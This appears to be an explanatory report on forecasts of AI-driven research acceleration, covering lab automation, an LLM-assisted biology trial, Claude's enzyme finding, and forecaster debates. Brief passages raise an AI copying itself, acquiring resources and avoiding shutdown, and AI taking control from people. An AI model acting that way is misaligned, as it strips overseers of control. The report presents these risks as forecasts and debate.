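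Design also accounted for little of the vaccines' development time. Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, drawing on years of earlier research into related viruses. American regulators authorized the vaccine in December, so designing it instantly would have saved less than 1 percent of those eleven months. Better drugs can shrink a trial, but researchers still need five years to learn whether patients stay well for that long.

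### Robots, novices and skilled hands

Automated laboratories reduce the part of the delay that comes from people. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, using earlier results to choose each new mixture, and found a catalyst six times as active as the one it started with. The robot worked through nights and weekends and cut much of the time between steps, but the reactions took as long as before.

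Checking the results of experiments can take longer than running them. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory originally reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists then reviewed the measurements and argued that the automatic analysis had misidentified many of the products and that none of them was a new material. The dispute lasted far longer than the 17 days of experiments.

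Most laboratories still depend on people to carry out experiments by hand, and a randomized trial tested whether language models could make up for a lack of training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks, three of which formed the core of a procedure for producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models with their safety filters off. Of the people with models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

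The models did help with some steps. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69 percent of the group with models succeeded, against 55 percent of the group without them. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for another task. People with models ordered their first materials sooner, though they got the order right about as often as everyone else. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

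Cells grew at the same speed for both groups, so the six-day difference came from one group making fewer mistakes or starting sooner. This makes the trial better evidence about manual skill than about Kelly's claim. It tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it can't show what an expert or a robot could do with a newer model. It shows that a system can beat experts on written biology questions while adding little to what beginners achieve in the lab.

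### The enzyme and the four years behind it

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported a discovery by the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), the agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20 and wrote a report on each. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria.

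The same search would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that the virus's repeats produce a series of short RNAs, as CRISPR's do. But nobody yet knows what the system is for, and other scientists haven't reviewed the results.

The 21 hours also don't include earlier work by other people. Previous studies had identified the enzyme, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes, and the databases hold decades of sequencing. A group at the University of Copenhagen had studied the system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that one of the group's scientists said they had been sharing their research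 with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. This makes it hard to assess whether the discovery was independent, though it doesn't show that the agents used the group's research.

If the agents did find the repeats independently, AI did months of searching in a day. If they relied on the Copenhagen group's work, some of the thinking itself took years. Either way, the search was the easiest part to speed up, because all the data already existed. Finding out what the system does will take experiments that nobody has run.

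### A limit worked through

Suppose biologists need ten rounds of experiments to turn such an enzyme into a useful tool. In each round they spend one week studying the last results and designing the next test, then two weeks growing cells and taking measurements, so the project takes 30 weeks. An AI can shorten it by thinking faster or by needing fewer rounds.

| Thinking speed | Rounds needed | Total time | Speed-up |
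|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 30 weeks | 1 |
| 10 times human | 10 | 21 weeks | 1.4 |
| Instant | 10 | 20 weeks | 1.5 |
| Instant | 4 | 8 weeks | 3.75 |
| Instant | 1 | 2 weeks | 15 |

Cutting the rounds of experiments from ten to four saves twelve weeks, while going from ten times human speed to instant thought saves one week. For a single project like this one, a tenfold speed-up would require the AI to succeed on its first attempt or invent a method that makes each round much shorter. AlphaFold provided such a method for protein structures, but it came after fifty years of measurements.

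A whole field can speed up more than any one project, because a hundred teams can pursue different ideas at once. Amodei's forecast relies on this, since he thinks most of the major discoveries don't depend on one another. But running a hundred projects takes a hundred times the benches, instruments and lab workers, and a company can't copy those the way it copies an AI. At Anthropic's laboratory, people still carry out every experiment, though Amodei hasn't ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment.

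## Expert surveys and direct exchanges between the camps

Proponents and skeptics have mostly read the same evidence, so several groups have tried to find out why they still disagree. These groups have brought the two camps together, had them write down predictions they share, and surveyed larger panels. This work can't settle who is right, because forecasts can't be checked until their dates arrive. But the exchanges have shown fairly precisely where the camps disagree, and some participants changed their minds after METR's report of November 2026.

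### An attempt to change minds in 2023

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this structured study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried participants were specialists in AI or its risks. Most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

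After weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median forecast was 20 percent and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved much toward the other. Yet both thought AI would probably outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about what would follow.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the organizers calculated that the answer to a top question would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average. People who expect very different things in the long run can still agree about the next few years, which makes their disagreement hard to test.

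Participants in the study estimated the risk of catastrophe, so their answers are only indirect evidence about an intelligence explosion. Someone who expected an explosion to go well would have given a low estimate.

### Two accounts of the same future

Much of the later argument has been about two works from April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a month-by-month story about the leading AI companies. Their AI first automates coding. This speeds up research until the companies can build AI that automates the rest of the research, and superintelligence follows before the end of 2027. Until then, the economy looks much as it did in 2025, and new factories start going up in 2028.

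Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They divide a technology's path into four stages: researchers invent a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and finally businesses, laws and customs adapt, which takes the longest.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they had barely discussed recursive self-improvement. They think the main limits on powerful AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore ask readers neither to abandon their view because of a breakthrough nor to adopt it because a new model disappoints. Their position is consistent, but it means hardly anything measured inside an AI company could count against it.

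Their essay made two predictions that are easier to check. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That counts against the persuasion prediction, though giving to a good cause isn't obviously against the donor's own interests.

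Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* "eerily accurate". They add that his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly got the direction wrong, and he conceded this.

### Kokotajlo and Narayanan

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already met on a podcast about the risk of human extinction, Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), whose hosts hoped to find common ground. In Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), recorded that June, they argued about how fast AI would change the world. Both expected the world to look much the same in 2027 as in 2025. Kokotajlo thought superintelligent AI would then need about a year to automate the whole economy, while Narayanan expected gradual change over decades.

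Narayanan distinguished tasks like chess from tasks like writing, and thought most work was more like writing. People are worse than machines at chess because they can't calculate enough moves, so more computation helps a lot. Writers are limited by what they know about the world, by disagreement over what good writing is, and by how far any text can persuade a reader.

Kokotajlo replied that superintelligence only has to be somewhat better than the best people at everything that matters, so it could exist even if AI could not write much better than the best human writers. Narayanan asked why a small advantage would speed anything up dramatically. Kokotajlo answered mostly by pointing to how fast AIs could work and how many there could be. For *AI 2027*, his team had asked people who do AI research how much slower they would work with less compute. He compared running AIs as researchers at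 30 times human speed on the same chips to making the whole company 30 times faster but giving it a thirtieth of the compute.

This was one of several methods behind the scenario's 25-fold acceleration of AI research, and its result depends heavily on the researchers' guesses. If a tenth of the compute would make people 2.5 times slower, as in the informal guess quoted under Greenblatt and Mallen's essay, a thirtieth would make them about 3.9 times slower, and the net gain would be about eightfold. Better judgment and many copies working in parallel could raise that gain, but they would have to roughly triple it to reach 25-fold.

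For work outside AI, Kokotajlo relied on the spread of human ability. Ordinary professionals are slower than very good ones, who are slower than the best in the world. If the spread has a long tail, he argued, it would be a strange coincidence for the physical limit to lie just above the best person so far. He guessed that superintelligent AI might reorganize an economy three to five times faster than the United States did in the Second World War. The argument gives a good reason to expect some room above the best humans, but no way to estimate how much. Money, suppliers and permission to take risks also account for part of the gap between the best rocket company and a slow one.

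Kokotajlo asked Narayanan for his own scenario and where it would diverge from *AI 2027*. Narayanan declined to pick a single scenario because he thinks policy and human choices could lead to too many different futures. He did describe a software industry in which engineers mainly talk to clients about what they need and AI writes programs for a single team or person. This general expectation is much harder to prove wrong than the detailed forecast in *AI 2027*.

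### Cotra and Narayanan

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, discussed the same limits with Narayanan for the magazine *Asterisk* in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). A central question was whether an AI that practices in closed environments, such as games and programming exercises, can carry its skills into messier work. Narayanan doubted it and expected AI to need slow, real-world experience, where mistakes have consequences. Cotra thought the transfer might be quick. She also worried that companies would use their best systems internally before anyone outside noticed how capable they were.

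Both treated fast transfer with little new data as important evidence, and both wanted companies to disclose more.

### What the rivals agreed on

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is surprisingly hard to find a position between the two accounts, though readers often look for one. They say each account is a complete view of how technology affects the world, and mixing parts of them can produce a contradiction. If their own view is wrong, they think it is probably entirely wrong. They also consider it the moderate view already.

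Narayanan and Kapoor may be too strict in doubting that a middle position exists. A person could consistently expect a fast software explosion and slow effects on hospitals and factories. But they are right that the two sides sometimes argue about different questions. For example, Alexander treats recursive self-improvement as a crux, and they say it isn't one for them.

Several of the authors tried to work out their differences at a workshop in July 2025. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, is the result. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who prepared the first draft.

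Most of their eleven points depend on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do almost everything they do faster and more cheaply. All six writers agreed that AI would be a normal technology until then, and that strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. *AI 2027* expects automated research to overcome such limits.

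The writers agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. So recursive self-improvement is closer to a crux for them than they had suggested.

A year later, some of the shared predictions can be checked. One concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported that the model scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

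| What the writers agreed in November 2025 | The record by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will speed up research, but not dramatically | In doubt: METR estimates that progress at Anthropic nearly doubled, mainly because of AI |
| By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3 | On course |
| In early 2029, AI will still be unable to discover new science independently | Already doubtful in mathematics |
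| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Undecided, though the *AI 2027* authors have since moved their forecasts earlier |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple errands such as booking a flight to Paris | Too early to judge |

Whether the prediction about science has come true depends on what "independently" means. OpenAI's model produced hundreds of mathematics manuscripts, but people supplied most of the problems. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the proof stands, it goes far beyond what the writers expected, though it has a human co-author.

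According to dkalish in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland and Kapoor found the same pattern in a separate debate. They agreed that artificial general intelligence wouldn't arrive overnight but disagreed widely about when it would arrive.

### Surveys and the wording of the question

A few articulate opponents may not represent AI researchers as a whole. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable coding and research systems to themselves.

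The 25 researchers interviewed broadly agreed that AI would progress from assistant to independent developer, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. Company researchers see more of the evidence, but people who expect an explosion may also be more likely to take such jobs, and the interviews can't separate these explanations. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, a result of 20 out of 25 would be consistent with a true share of about 59 to 93 percent of all such researchers.

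Larger panels give later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

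The word "every" makes this definition very demanding, since a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay the date for years. In *My AI Opinions*, written for Astral Codex Ten at about the same time, Alexander defined AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2034. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, but he called the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He wrote that nobody knows what happens when a company has far more talent than compute, and that the process "could fizzle out completely".

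Neither forecast directly covered acceleration, but METR and the Forecasting Research Institute did in a small pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). They asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to make about three years' worth of progress in one year before 2029. Participants generally thought this unlikely but far from impossible. METR's later finding at Anthropic doesn't settle the question, because its central estimate is well below threefold and it covers only one company.

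### Who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has revised its forecasts in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's was 2031. By the time of the joint article, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. All three therefore thought events would probably move more slowly than in the scenario they had written.

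METR's report reversed the trend. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Adding AI's share of the rise, 80 percent of 0.9, to the old pace of 1 gives roughly this figure. They put this speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was under 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

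The whole team now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without it. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying his median had been about 2030.

Lifland and colleagues use several methods to estimate the new date. Extrapolating recent progress in AI's research judgment linearly gives the second half of 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and a later date if they also assume that AI's effect was only 1.2-fold in May.

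The agreement between these routes is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them start from METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, and an error in either source would affect every route that relies on it. The full model had also just failed badly, and the team couldn't determine why. Keeping the few simulated futures that fit the surprise makes sense if only the model's settings were wrong, but not if the model was missing something. The team published quickly because of the urgency and warned that its modeling might contain errors, but doubted they would change the conclusion.

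Paul Christiano also changed his view. He heads the Alignment Research Center, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and once ran AI safety for the US government's AI Safety Institute. He told Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of AI taking control from people in that time closer to 10 percent than 1 percent. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

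Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano on the two developments that changed his mind. AI had become much better at research problems in mathematics and computer science, and METR had reported on Anthropic. Christiano found it especially important that progress had roughly doubled despite diminishing returns and limited compute. He said his most obvious past mistake was underestimating the speed of AI progress.

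The interview was less adversarial than Kokotajlo's exchange with Narayanan, since Patel is himself a proponent. They discussed two possible tests of Christiano's view: whether skills learned in simulation work in reality, and why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Christiano disagrees with Narayanan on the point Cotra had raised, because he thinks a system trained entirely inside a data center could still become too capable for people to control.

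The numbers are less exact than they look. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compares the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if people build AI as fast as they can. He adds that no quantitative model or set of similar past events supports any such figure, so it is a subjective opinion.

Not every change of mind adds new evidence, either. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his forecasts when he heard the interview, and he says in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that it led him to shorten them further. METR had partly influenced Christiano's own change of view. Three people who revise their views one after another may be responding, directly or indirectly, to the same measurement.

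Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks some people are overreacting. He argues that they should have revised their views months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already describing the acceleration. An outside check is still useful because companies have an interest in what they say about themselves, and this one surprised even well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

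| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Alexander, about June | AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | 50 percent by 2034 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
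| Christiano, November | Superintelligence, if developers don't slow down | About one in three within a year |
| Erdil, November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

### Who did not

Ege Erdil, who once argued at Epoch AI that compute would be a bottleneck, now works at Google DeepMind. In late November, he debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil said their main disagreement was whether better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data, could sustain many orders of magnitude of progress. He put the chance of this happening within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

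They agreed that this gap was small for practical purposes, because a serious plan is already needed at a 20 percent chance. The gap is also small in terms of evidence, since moving from 20 to 50 percent takes evidence only four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't. For the two groups of 2023, whose medians were 0.12 and 20 percent, the same calculation gives a factor of about 200, though they were forecasting a different event.

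Kokotajlo and Erdil also made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Most people would call the progress Erdil expects rapid, but he doesn't regard it as an explosion.

Naam remains skeptical because of how AI performs on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares benchmark-based estimates with new records from OpenAI and Google. With 80 percent success, AI completed research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustments for unclear assignments and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

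A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If the length of real tasks doubled every 131 days, as METR's benchmark figure has since 2023, the gap would close in under two years. Naam's argument therefore depends on his other finding, that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than that between June and October. Harder assignments could again explain some of the slow growth. He also cites an analysis in which Imas and Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to rising spending and other inputs.

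In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, given before METR's report, Narayanan explained why he was "not losing sleep" over recursive self-improvement. He called the normal technology framework correct and useful unless a discontinuity occurs. A doubling of progress inside one company wouldn't necessarily be a discontinuity, and his argument was always mainly about what happens after a company has a better model.

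### Smith's doubt about the whole debate

Noah Smith thinks both camps overrate the question. He argues in Noahpinion that if an explosion is possible, it will happen, because competition makes a complete halt to AI progress unrealistic. Halving the pace might only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He also thinks an explosion might be hard to tell apart from the progress AI has already made. In three years it has gone from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody counts that as an explosion.

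Christiano would value two extra years more. He wants companies to use such a delay to secure their models against theft, because a company can no longer stop the race by stopping its own work once its model has been stolen. Smith's argument also makes the question more important than he admits. He thinks slowing down might let safety research keep up if progress is steady, but that an explosion would outpace it immediately. Anyone deciding whether a slowdown is worthwhile would therefore need to know which to expect.
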